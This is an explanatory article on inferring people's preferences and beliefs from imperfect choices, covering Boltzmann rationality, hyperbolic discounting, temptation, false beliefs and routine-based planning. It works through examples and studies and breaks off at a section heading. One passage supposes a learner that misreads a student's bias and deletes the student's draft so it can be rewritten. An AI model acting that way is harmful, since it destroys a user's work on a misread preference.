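# Inferring preferences and beliefs from the choices of people who plan imperfectly

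## How a learner infers what a person wants from what they do

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what someone values from their choices. Economists use it to predict how households would respond to an unprecedented tax change, psychologists use it to explain how people read one another's intentions, and computer scientists use it to build software that serves its users without a written list of what they want. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used data from 110 million Google Maps trips. Engineers estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

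Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how their choices relate to their wants, and in ordinary life the two don't always match. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose a learner, the system that does the inferring, has a year of records showing that the person smoked on 360 days and didn't on 5. It can predict very well whether the person will smoke tomorrow. But if it also infers that the person would rather be a smoker than not, it is wrong, at least by the person's own account.

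Many people make a choice every day that they want to stop making. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in *Adult Smoking Cessation* (2024) that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half tried, and 8.8% succeeded. The first figure may be too high, because estimates near 70% tend to come from single questions, often with only yes or no as answers, according to *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure*. But even if the true share were one in ten, nearly three million American smokers would want to quit.

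### The parts of the model

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of successive choices, so that they can state precisely what the learner is trying to recover. A *state* contains whatever matters for what happens next, such as whether there is a pack of cigarettes in the house and how long ago the person last smoked. In each state the person takes an *action*, which here is to smoke or not. The *transition* probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

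The *reward function* r(s, a) is the formal stand-in for preferences. It gives a number for each state and action that measures how much the person values it, and it need have nothing to do with money or prizes. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t days away counts for γ to the power t of its face value. (Economists often write this factor as β, a letter that machine-learning researchers use for something else.)

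People act on what they think will happen. Their *beliefs* are the probabilities they assign to states of the world and to the results of actions, and these may be wrong. A *policy* is the person's full pattern of behaviour, the probability of each action in each state. Between the two sits the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function and beliefs into a policy, with all its biases and limits. A perfect planner computes a value Q for every action, which counts the immediate reward and the discounted value of acting well afterwards:

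Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. It then takes the action with the highest Q.

People with the same reward function may smoke for different reasons, such as discounting the future heavily or doubting that they will benefit from quitting. In an invented example, a day of smoking is worth 0, the first day without cigarettes −3, and every smoke-free day after that 0.5. With a discount factor of γ, quitting for good is worth −3 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.9, this is 1.5, and the person quits. If γ = 0.8, it is −1, and the person smokes. A person with γ = 0.9 also smokes if they believe there is only an even chance of ever feeling the later benefits, because quitting then seems worth −0.75.

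### Running the planner backwards

A learner that sees only the actions has to reason from effect to cause. Bayes' rule gives the form:

P(reward, beliefs, planner | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, beliefs, planner) × P(reward, beliefs, planner)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each combination was before the learner saw any actions. The term before it is the likelihood. To compute it for one combination, the learner runs the planner forward and multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the person took. Evans and colleagues do this for combinations that differ in what the person values, what they believe, how they discount the future and how noisily they choose.

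A learner can infer more from one unusual action than from a year of routine if the routine is equally probable under each explanation it is considering. Suppose two explanations of the smoker's behavior start out equally plausible. In the first, the person likes smoking and plans well. In the second, the person would rather not smoke but gives in whenever a cigarette is within reach. If the probability of smoking on an ordinary day is 0.95 under both, a year of ordinary days leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Then one Sunday night the person flushes the rest of the pack down the toilet. If the probability of that is 0.01 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second, the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the second, which gives it a probability of about 0.91.

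Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations the learner started with, so the second candidate has to be one of them. If every candidate is a person who plans well, the learner can interpret flushing the pack only as strange behavior from a contented smoker.

### The Boltzmann-rational rule

Nobody follows a plan to the letter, so the likelihood needs some room for departures from the best action. Most researchers use the Boltzmann-rational rule, also known as softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

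P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely a person's choices follow their values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. They make large mistakes less often than small ones. With two options and β = 1, they pick the worse option about 27% of the time if its value is lower by 1, and less than 1% of the time if its value is lower by 5.

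A commuter who takes the bus on 80% of mornings and the train on the other 20% is four times as likely to take the bus as the train. Under the rule, this ratio equals exp(β × (Q of bus − Q of train)), so β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. The bus is better by 1.39 if β = 1, but by only 0.69 if β = 2. Observing more mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it wouldn't show which value of β is right. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it uniquely, given the assumptions. Here only the product of β and the difference in value is identifiable.

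A person's choices still determine the ratios between differences in value when β is unknown. If the same commuter, with the same β, picks the bus over a bicycle 60% of the time, the product of β and the difference in value is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The bus's lead over the train is therefore 3.4 times its lead over the bicycle, whatever β is. For a neighbour who takes the bus on 95% of mornings, the product is ln 19, about 2.94, but we cannot tell from the two travel records whether the neighbour cares more about the bus or just chooses more carefully. The records also don't fix a zero point, because adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves the probabilities unchanged.

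In practice, people who build these systems choose a value for β and keep it fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the norm in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Builders typically use the same β for every annotator and every comparison.

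### Why noise cannot stand in for a repeated mistake

Under the Boltzmann-rational rule with any β above 0, the best action is always the most probable one. The person can still slip and choose a worse action, but each slip is independent of the last, given the state the person is in, so slips average out over many days.

Suppose a person smokes on 360 days of the year and doesn't on the other 5. If each day is a fresh choice between the same two options, the best estimate of β times the difference in utility is ln 72, or about 4.3, in favour of smoking. If the learner assumes instead that not smoking is better, the closest it can come to the data is β = 0, which makes each day's choice a coin flip and the year's record less probable by a factor of about 10 to the power 98. A learner restricted to this kind of noise therefore has to conclude that the person prefers to smoke, and more data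 of the same kind makes it more confident.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long work will take. Random noise has no such tendency, so a learner that models mistakes as noise cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the student does this every term, a preference for finishing late will seem to explain the behaviour better than noise does.

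Knowing that people tend to underestimate would settle the matter. This is the reason to model *structured suboptimality*, which means departures from the best action that follow a pattern a model can describe. But assuming the wrong pattern can also do harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a learner that attributes the student's behaviour to overvaluing short-term rewards. It might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. The learner also cannot identify the planner from the data alone, because with no restriction on the planner, any reward function can fit any behaviour.

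Lowering β for biased choices sometimes helps. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each human comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, and reduced β for the suspect ones. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often, even on data where biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one. But β never drops below zero in their scheme, so a biased comparison still shifts the inferred reward in the wrong direction, only by less. To use the mistake as evidence of what the annotator wanted, the learner would need a model of the bias's direction.

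A low β also fits most paths moderately well but none of them closely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. If the learner's model gives her one fixed destination, it can account for this only with a low β. The paper's richer models let her change her mind or run an errand on the way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three goals each dot was heading for. The model with changeable goals matched those ratings best. A learner with too few explanations may treat orderly behaviour as noise, whether the person has changed her mind or is making a systematic mistake.

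The Boltzmann rule is a strange model of a limited mind in any case. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action. Under this rule, the person works out those values without error, and randomness enters only when they choose.

### Where the ideas came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The core inference of this "revealed preference" approach is that a rational consumer values any cheaper bundle of goods less than the bundle they chose (Laffont, *Revelation of Preferences*, 2018). On Samuelson's definition, a smoker who says they want to quit prefers to smoke, and their stated wish doesn't count as a preference. Economists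 adopted his method but mostly rejected his definition, and the view of preferences as mental rankings now appears to dominate. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality challenged the assumption that people choose rationally, describing people who cannot compute the best option and settle for one that is good enough.

The mathematics of choices over time came from econometrics. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices, a field now known as dynamic discrete choice. Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. They found that many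 reward functions fit the same policy, and proposed rules of thumb for picking one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead put a probability distribution over the whole set. Two years later Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the same inversion, which they called inverse planning, as a theory of how people understand each other.

Economics and machine learning had by then reached the same softmax formula, with different stories about where the randomness comes from. In Rust's version the person makes no mistakes. Each morning the commuter's reward for each option includes a *preference shock*, something the commuter knows and the analyst cannot see, such as a heavy bag or rain at the bus stop. If the shocks are independent draws from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, the choice probabilities come out as softmax with β = 1/σ. The IRL literature has tended to get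 there by favouring the most random policy that fits the data, or by treating the randomness as error, as Ramachandran and Amir do. (A cost on acquiring information leads to the formula as well.)

The explanations can differ in the value they give to having options. A commuter who expects fresh shocks tomorrow gains from having both a bus and a train, because one of them may suit the morning better. With two equally good options and σ = 1, that flexibility is worth ln 2, about 0.69, but a learner that treats the randomness as plain error gives it no value. The explanations differ more in what they imply about the person. If the commuter takes the train on one in five mornings, an economist concludes that the train was the better choice on those mornings, while a learner in the error tradition sees those trips as mistakes that a helpful assistant might have pointed out.

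Rawat and Rust argue that people are not perfect optimisers, since a program can beat every human at chess. They also find relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people with bounded rationality, or on telling whether someone chose badly because they could not work out the best action or because they believed something false.

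## Inferring preferences together with false beliefs and temptation

People sometimes act against their own interests because they believe something false or because they abandon a good plan when a temptation is close. Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers both possibilities while it works out what a person wants. It has to infer the person's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together, because each inference depends on the others. For example, if someone walks up to a closed noodle shop, we can only conclude that they wanted noodles if they thought the shop was open.

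### What the learner infers

Each explanation the learner considers is a complete description of a person, with five parts:

- a prior belief p(s), such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open
- a reward function, which Evans and colleagues call a utility function
- a type, which fixes whether the person discounts the future at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own changes of mind
- a discount constant k, which sets how steeply they discount
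- a noise parameter, which is the β of the Boltzmann-rational rule under another letter

The person in this model updates their belief by Bayes' rule when they see something new, such as a "closed" sign. The learner uses the same rule to calculate how likely each description of the person is. Evans and colleagues chose a prior that treats the parts of a description as independent and every value within a fixed range as equally likely. They wrote the candidate people as short computer programs, divided the continuous quantities into a grid, and had the learner work through every combination.

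### Hyperbolic discounting

The perfect planner in the previous section multiplied the value of a reward d days away by γ^d. Evans and colleagues instead use *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies it by 1/(1 + kd). This factor falls steeply over the first few days and then flattens out.

The shape of the discount curve makes people change their minds as the rewards get closer. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. But 30 days earlier, the $100 was worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 was worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person planned to wait for the $110. The preference flips when the $100 is nine days away and both amounts are worth 10.

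This can't happen with an exponential discount. The $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100 however far away the two payments are, so someone who plans to wait does wait. Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

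People reverse their preferences in experiments. A large literature finds that they discount money hyperbolically, according to *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, although some researchers doubt that choices about money are a good measure of time preferences.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person's choices depend on their expectations as well as their discount function, because the value of a first step depends on what they expect to do next. Someone who foresees a change of mind may plan around it. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguished *naive* people, who don't foresee their future lapses, from *sophisticated* people, who do.

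Evans and colleagues turn this into a difference of one term. The person values an action a, taken in state s after a delay of d steps, as

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where the average runs over the next states s′ and the next actions a′ that the person expects. The formula refers to itself, so the person works forward through the whole plan, with d growing by one at each step. When they actually act, d is 0.

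The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner predicts the next action as if the delay were still d + 1, so they assume their later self will weigh things as they do now, from a distance. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because they know the temptation will be immediate.

Skalse and Abate give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. A gym membership costs 1. One step later, exercising costs 16, and one step after that the benefits are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which beats staying at home for 0. But once the person owns the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person sees this coming and doesn't buy. (Skalse and Abate also describe a *resolute* person, who sticks to the plan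 that looked best at the start, and so buys the membership and exercises.)

A learner that assumes people plan well can explain the unused gym membership only as noise, because paying for a gym and going home is worse than just going home, whatever the person thinks of exercise.

Rabin and O'Donoghue found that sophisticated people, who foresee their own lapses in self-control, procrastinate less over unpleasant tasks. But they are also more prone to take pleasures too early, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway has less reason to hold out today.

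Allowing for temptation can also change a learner's estimate of how much a person cares about something. In slides for the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises a friend comments on a draft, then does nothing until the deadline. Writing the comments lowers the person's utility by 1 and brings a reward R on each remaining day of an eight-day episode. A planner who doesn't discount would do the work if R were above about 1/6, since they would collect the reward on six days. A learner that assumes such a planner therefore infers a very low R and attributes the empty promise to noise.

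A naive discounter could care much more. With k = 1, they make the promise if R is above about 0.41, because doing the work tomorrow looks worthwhile. When tomorrow comes, waiting one more day halves the felt burden of the work, a reduction of 0.5, but gives up a benefit that feels worth R/2. So they put the work off every day if R is below 1. In Evans and colleagues' simulation, both learners inferred that R was low, but the one that allowed for discounting gave the higher estimate.

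### Two walks to lunch

The paper's main example is set in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same donut chain. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, but turns aside and eats at a donut shop. Her route is a poor plan whether she wanted the café or a donut, because she could have kept walking to the café or gone to the other donut branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop that tempted Alice.

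If both women know the area, Alice walks as a naive planner would, and Beth walks as a sophisticated planner with similar tastes would. The learner infers that Alice either is naive or chooses very noisily. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, or she wouldn't have headed for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the donut shop.

An example with invented numbers shows how narrow this range is. Suppose that the nearer donut shop is 5 steps from the start and the café is 8. After 5 steps towards the café, Alice is one step from the other donut shop and three from the café. A donut is worth 10, the café is worth V, walking carries no penalty and k = 1.

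- At the start, the nearer donut shop is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the café V/9. She heads for the café only if V is above 15.
- At the turning, the donut shop is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café V/4. She gives in only if V is below 20.

The range of V also depends on k. At k = 0.5, V has to lie between 14.3 and 16.7. Below k = 1/7, no value of V works, because Alice doesn't discount steeply enough to change her mind. The learner therefore can't estimate the rewards first and the discounting afterwards, so it computes a *joint posterior*, a probability for every combination of the parts.

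Beth's walk restricts the combinations in a similar way. If her detour takes 9 steps, then at k = 1 she chooses it only if V is between 16.7 and 20. With a lower V she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and with a higher one she could trust herself on the direct road. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their own version, where the best explanations of Beth's walk keep the café's value and the discount constant in balance. (Their version also splits the reward of each meal into a part on arrival and a part one step later, so that a meal can be tempting without being good overall.)

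### The closed noodle shop

Now suppose the noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed, and the learner doesn't know whether she knew that. She may have taken that route to avoid donuts, or she may have gone out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

The learner's estimate of how much she likes noodles then depends on its estimate of her beliefs. If she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the walk is equally probable however much she likes them, so the walk is no evidence of her preference.

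Temptation is at a disadvantage as an explanation of Beth's detour because it fits few reward functions. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that V is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. Only one sophisticated planner in twelve would then have a V between 16.7 and 20 and take the detour. The false-belief explanation requires only that Beth like noodles enough. If half of the people who thought the noodle shop was open would take the detour, it is six times as likely under a false belief as under temptation. The learner would then end up finding the two explanations equally likely only if it had started out thinking that people who plan around temptation are six times as common as people who are wrong about the shop.

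Observing more of Beth's walks could weaken some explanations of her route. If she took the long way round again the next day, the noodle shop would no longer be a good explanation, because by then she would know it was closed.

### Preferring the less frequent choice

The learner can infer from several walks that a person prefers the restaurant they visit less often. Evans and colleagues gave it data on three lunch trips by one person, who went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour. A road was closed on one of the donut trips. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, and this rose as Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. It had to treat the café trip as noise, which made its predictions of future lunches vague.

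"Preferred" here means having the higher reward before any discounting. With this definition, Evans and colleagues favor what a person wants when planning lunch from a distance over what the same person wants when standing outside the donut shop. They could have made the opposite choice, and observing any number of lunches would not show which choice is right.

### How people explain the same walks

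To test whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the walks to people and asked what they made of them.

In Experiment 1, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew the walker was well informed, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the highest-rated explanation was that the donut tempted her, and for Beth it was that she was avoiding temptation. Alternatives such as wanting variety were rated lower. But the design made this result likely, because it established a liking for the café, ruled out false beliefs, and included temptation among the explanations.

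In Experiment 2, people saw a single walk, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Of these people, 31 explained a version of Alice's walk and 40 explained a version of Beth's with the noodle shop closed. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One thought that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, and another thought that he might just like the second shop more.

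The learner also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation, because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of rewards. Its scores measured how well each kind of explanation predicted the walk, not how common false beliefs and temptations are in real life.

In Experiment 3, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them inferred that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the learner's 0.59, but the first number is a share of people and the second is a probability. If all 50 people had thought there was a 59% chance that the person preferred the café and had given their best guess, all 50 would have answered "the café". The figures should match only if people give each answer with the probability they assign to it.

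The result is also less precise than it looks. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which is already wide enough to include an even split, and the usual margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The experiment is better evidence against the simpler idea that people assume someone's most frequent choice is their favorite, because hardly anyone would have picked the café if that were true.

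### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger and more precise test of joint inference. The test covers what a person sees, believes and wants, but not temptation.

In the main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

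The learner reaches this conclusion by running three steps backwards. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then plans an efficient route to the food he wants, with a small cost for each step. He chooses actions by the Boltzmann-rational rule. For a single action, the posterior is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, prior belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(prior belief, desires, situation)

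The inference depends largely on the fact that walking takes effort. The student wouldn't have gone around the building unless he thought there might be something better there, and he wouldn't have come back if he had preferred the Lebanese truck he found. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, the learner could have inferred much less about how he ranks the other two.

In Experiment 1, 16 people watched animations of 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. In Experiment 2, 176 people knew which carts the walker preferred but couldn't see where they were, and had to work out the locations from the walker's path. Baker and colleagues compared the full learner with a version in which the walker always knows where everything is, a version that ignores the effort of walking, and a set of simple rules based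 on motion alone. The table shows the correlation between each model's judgements and the average human judgement on scenarios held back from the fitting.

| | Desires (Exp. 1) | Beliefs (Exp. 1) | Cart locations (Exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full learner | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion rules only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

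A learner that leaves out false beliefs also does worse at inferring desires, which supports inferring beliefs and desires together. The evidence on beliefs is more mixed. The motion rules matched people's judgements about beliefs almost exactly as well as the full learner did, though they needed ten fitted weights and most of their predictions fell into two clusters. In Experiment 2 they did much worse, even with 48 weights.

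For someone interested in imperfect planners, the most important detail is that Baker and colleagues dropped five of their original 78 scenarios from the analysis because the walker's behaviour didn't fit the assumption of rationality. So the figures of 0.91 and 0.78 apply to people who might be wrong about where the trucks are but plan sensibly given what they think, which excludes Alice at the donut shop.

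### Human judges as a standard

Both studies use human judgement as the standard for a good inference. Evans and colleagues justify this by assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, everyday situations. The experiments show that people explain behaviour by false beliefs and temptation rather than by random error, and that a learner can infer similar explanations from the same evidence.

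But comparisons with human judges can't show that the inferred preferences are correct. Alice and the student are figures on a grid, so there are no facts about what they wanted to check the judgments against. If people share a bias in how they read others, a learner that matches them will share it too. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when they walk towards food, and expect others to do the same, but may then carry that expectation over to situations where others plan badly. In those situations, a learner could match human judges closely and still overestimate how rational the person is.

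Evans and colleagues called better standards a priority for further work. One alternative is to simulate people with known rewards and biases and see whether the learner recovers them.

### Later work

More recent papers mostly extend the approach to larger problems and still assume sensible planning. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), one simulated agent infers another's goal and changing beliefs from its actions, using a Boltzmann rule based on the estimated cost of the best plan. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also infers a goal and a belief together, and starts by assuming that an object could be in any of its possible locations.

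Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which five parts would describe a person. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that instead proposes a model of the person for the question at hand, adjusts it step by step, and then uses it to infer beliefs and goals. The system still assumes that the person acts rationally given those beliefs and goals. A learner with that assumption could conclude from Alice's lunch that she likes the second donut shop, that she had a false belief about the first, or that her choice was noise, but not that she changed her mind.

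Besides temptation and false beliefs, a learner can mistake the effects of a relationship for a preference. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) considers two people who share several dishes at a meal. A standard learner concludes that each wanted to try several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to do it. The paper adds their relationship to the model, so that a learner can also consider whether they share because they are close.

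## People who plan through subgoals and familiar routines

In Evans and colleagues' model, Alice and Beth weigh every step of the walk to lunch. Real people usually plan in larger pieces. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, then follows a familiar routine. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) points out that this person may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. A learner that assumes they considered every possible trip may infer that they like riding in taxis.

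### Options

An *option* is a ready-made routine of several actions that the person selects as one unit. It has three parts:

- a policy, which gives the action to take in each state while the routine runs
- an initiation set, which contains the states where the person can start it
- a termination function, which gives the chance that the routine ends in each state

A single action counts as an option that ends after one step, so a person can mix routines with single actions. To choose among them, the person uses what *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes as a high-level policy.

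Cundy and Filan give the example of a taxi driver who works one square east of a landmark, B. The driver knows the way to work by heart, so to reach B they drive to work and then go one square west. Coming from the west, they may drive past B and double back.

Driving the familiar route to work and then turning back to B can be a good plan for a driver who makes mistakes, though a perfect planner would never do it. In an invented example, B is six squares away along a straight road, and the driver goes the wrong way on 20% of the steps they choose one at a time. Choosing every step this way, they gain 0.6 of a square per step on average and need about 10 steps to reach B. The routine takes them seven squares to work without a mistake, and the one square back to B takes about 1.7 steps on average, for a total of about 8.7 steps. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational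 cost* describes how well-chosen subgoals also save planning time, which can be worth a slightly longer route.

### Adding up routines that nobody sees

In Cundy and Filan's model, the driver follows the Boltzmann-rational rule but chooses among options instead of single actions. When valuing an option, the driver also counts what comes after it and allows for their own later mistakes, whereas the perfect planner expects to act well from then on. Inside a routine, the driver makes few or no mistakes.

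The learner sees the driver's moves but not the options behind them. Five moves east could be five separate decisions, one routine, or a short routine and a few single steps. The learner therefore considers every sequence of options that could have produced the moves, and adds up the probabilities:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | reward)

The first factor is 1 if the routines follow fixed rules, and can be lower if they involve some randomness. The second factor is a product of Boltzmann probabilities, one for each option the driver chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward function, as before.

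The number of terms in this sum grows exponentially. If any stretch of a route could be a routine, there are 2^(L−1) ways to divide a route of L steps, which is 512 for 10 steps and more than half a million for 20. Cundy and Filan count by destination instead. With m landmarks where routines can end, each within reach of n other places, they get n^m possible sequences. The learner could drop the unlikely sequences, but Cundy and Filan warn that it might then discard the right one if its model of people is slightly wrong.

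The learner can compute the sum faster by keeping a running total for each point on the route, because in this model the driver's next choice depends only on where they are. It computes each total from the totals at earlier points and the chance of getting from each of those points to the current one with a single option. A route of 20 steps has only 210 pairs of points.

The growth is harder to avoid when the learner doesn't know which routines the driver has. A grid of 25 squares allows 4^25, or about 10^15, fixed rules for which way to turn in each square, and a driver could know any combination of them.

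### Five taxi rides

Cundy and Filan tested their learner on a simulated driver in a five-by-five grid, who picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them at their destination. Each move costs 1, a successful delivery earns 20, and a failed pick-up or drop-off costs 10. Up to five squares are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them, and the learner has to work out which. Cundy and Filan put the number of candidate reward functions at about 6.7 million. (This matches the number of ordered lists of up to five squares. If the order doesn't matter, there are 68,406.)

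The driver had routines for reaching squares near two of the landmarks. A learner whose model included these routines kept assigning a high probability to the true reward function as it observed more trips, up to five. For a standard learner, which assumed that the driver chose every move separately, that probability fell toward zero.

More data can make the standard learner less accurate because the driver keeps making the same detour. In the straight-road example, suppose the learner assumes that each choice is right with probability 0.8. Driving past B is a wrong choice if the driver only wants to reach B, but a right one if the driver also enjoys the square beyond it, so each such trip is four times as probable under the second explanation. A learner that initially assigns the first explanation 100 times the probability of the second will rate the second about 10 times as likely as the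 first after five trips, and about 10,000 times as likely after ten. It treats each detour as a fresh decision, although the driver may have learned the routine years ago and never reconsidered it.

A learner that models the driver's routine can explain the detour under either reward function, so the detour hardly changes the odds between the two. The learner has to infer the driver's preferences from other trips.

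In a second test, the learner wasn't given the routines. It started with equal probability on each of about 700 possible sets of up to three routines, where each routine followed the shortest path to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the standard learner gave it less than 0.03. These results came under favorable conditions, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the learner's model assumed and the learner had the correct value of β.

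### Clicking through Wikipedia

Cundy and Filan also tried the method on real people, using thousands of games of Wikispeedia. A player tries to get from one random Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The modelled player loses 1 for each click and gains 20 for reaching the target. The options are routines for getting to the articles that players visit most often, starting with "United States", "Europe" and "United Kingdom".

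The learner was given the first few clicks of a game and had to pick the player's target from two articles equally far from the current page. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, the learner was right 62% of the time without routines and 66% with them. The best fit had about 150 routines, which Cundy and Filan find a plausible number of topics for a player to know well. An earlier method by West and Leskovec, which used hand-designed features of the pages, still did better.

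This experiment tests whether the learner can predict goals. The game assigns each player a target article, so we can check the inferred goal, which we couldn't do for Alice's lunch. But Cundy and Filan fixed the rewards in advance, and the learner inferred only which article the player was trying to reach. The result also doesn't show that players have routines in any strong sense. Someone who clicks on "United States" first may know that page well, or may not know a shorter path.

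### When the stop is part of the task

In other models, the structure is part of the task, and the person has good reason to follow it. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes a warehouse where workers collect items on the way to a delivery point. Each job has one or more lists of required items, and the worker follows one list per trip. Workers may pick up extra items only if this doesn't lengthen the trip.

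Detours are strong evidence in this setting, because a worker would go out of their way only for a required item. Passing an item on a shortest path is much weaker evidence, since the worker might have gone that way anyway, but repeated trips strengthen it. If a third of the shortest paths pass a certain item, the chance that all eight of a worker's trips pass it by coincidence is about 1 in 6,600.

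Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 people eight paths for each of 22 jobs and asked how many lists each job had and what was on them. Their learner's answers had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers. The correlation was only 0.644 for a version that considered each path separately and so couldn't detect when several trips shared a list. In one job, every path was a shortest path, and both the learner and the participants still identified the two lists.

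Suppose a worker goes several squares out of the way to pass item 5. Nakahashi and colleagues' learner infers that the worker needs the item. Cundy and Filan's learner could instead infer that the worker is following a familiar route that happens to go that way. Fetching item 5 would save the worker a trip if they need it, but would be useless if they are only following a familiar route.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) apply the task-based approach to a larger problem in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*. A cook could be making any of more than 1,000 meals, each of which breaks down into dishes and then into actions such as chopping an onion. The researchers couldn't add up the probabilities of all the plans for a meal, so they approximated the sum with a single plan. After seeing 40% of the cook's actions, their learner's first guess was right 44% of the time,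 against 33% for an earlier method. After 80% of the actions, the earlier method did better, at 92% against 80%.

Zhang and colleagues give the learner the recipes, but the system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has to find the structure itself. It assumes that the demonstrator plans sensibly within limits. From a few demonstrations, it infers a short program that can include subgoals and the order of steps.

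### A subgoal, a habit or something valued for itself

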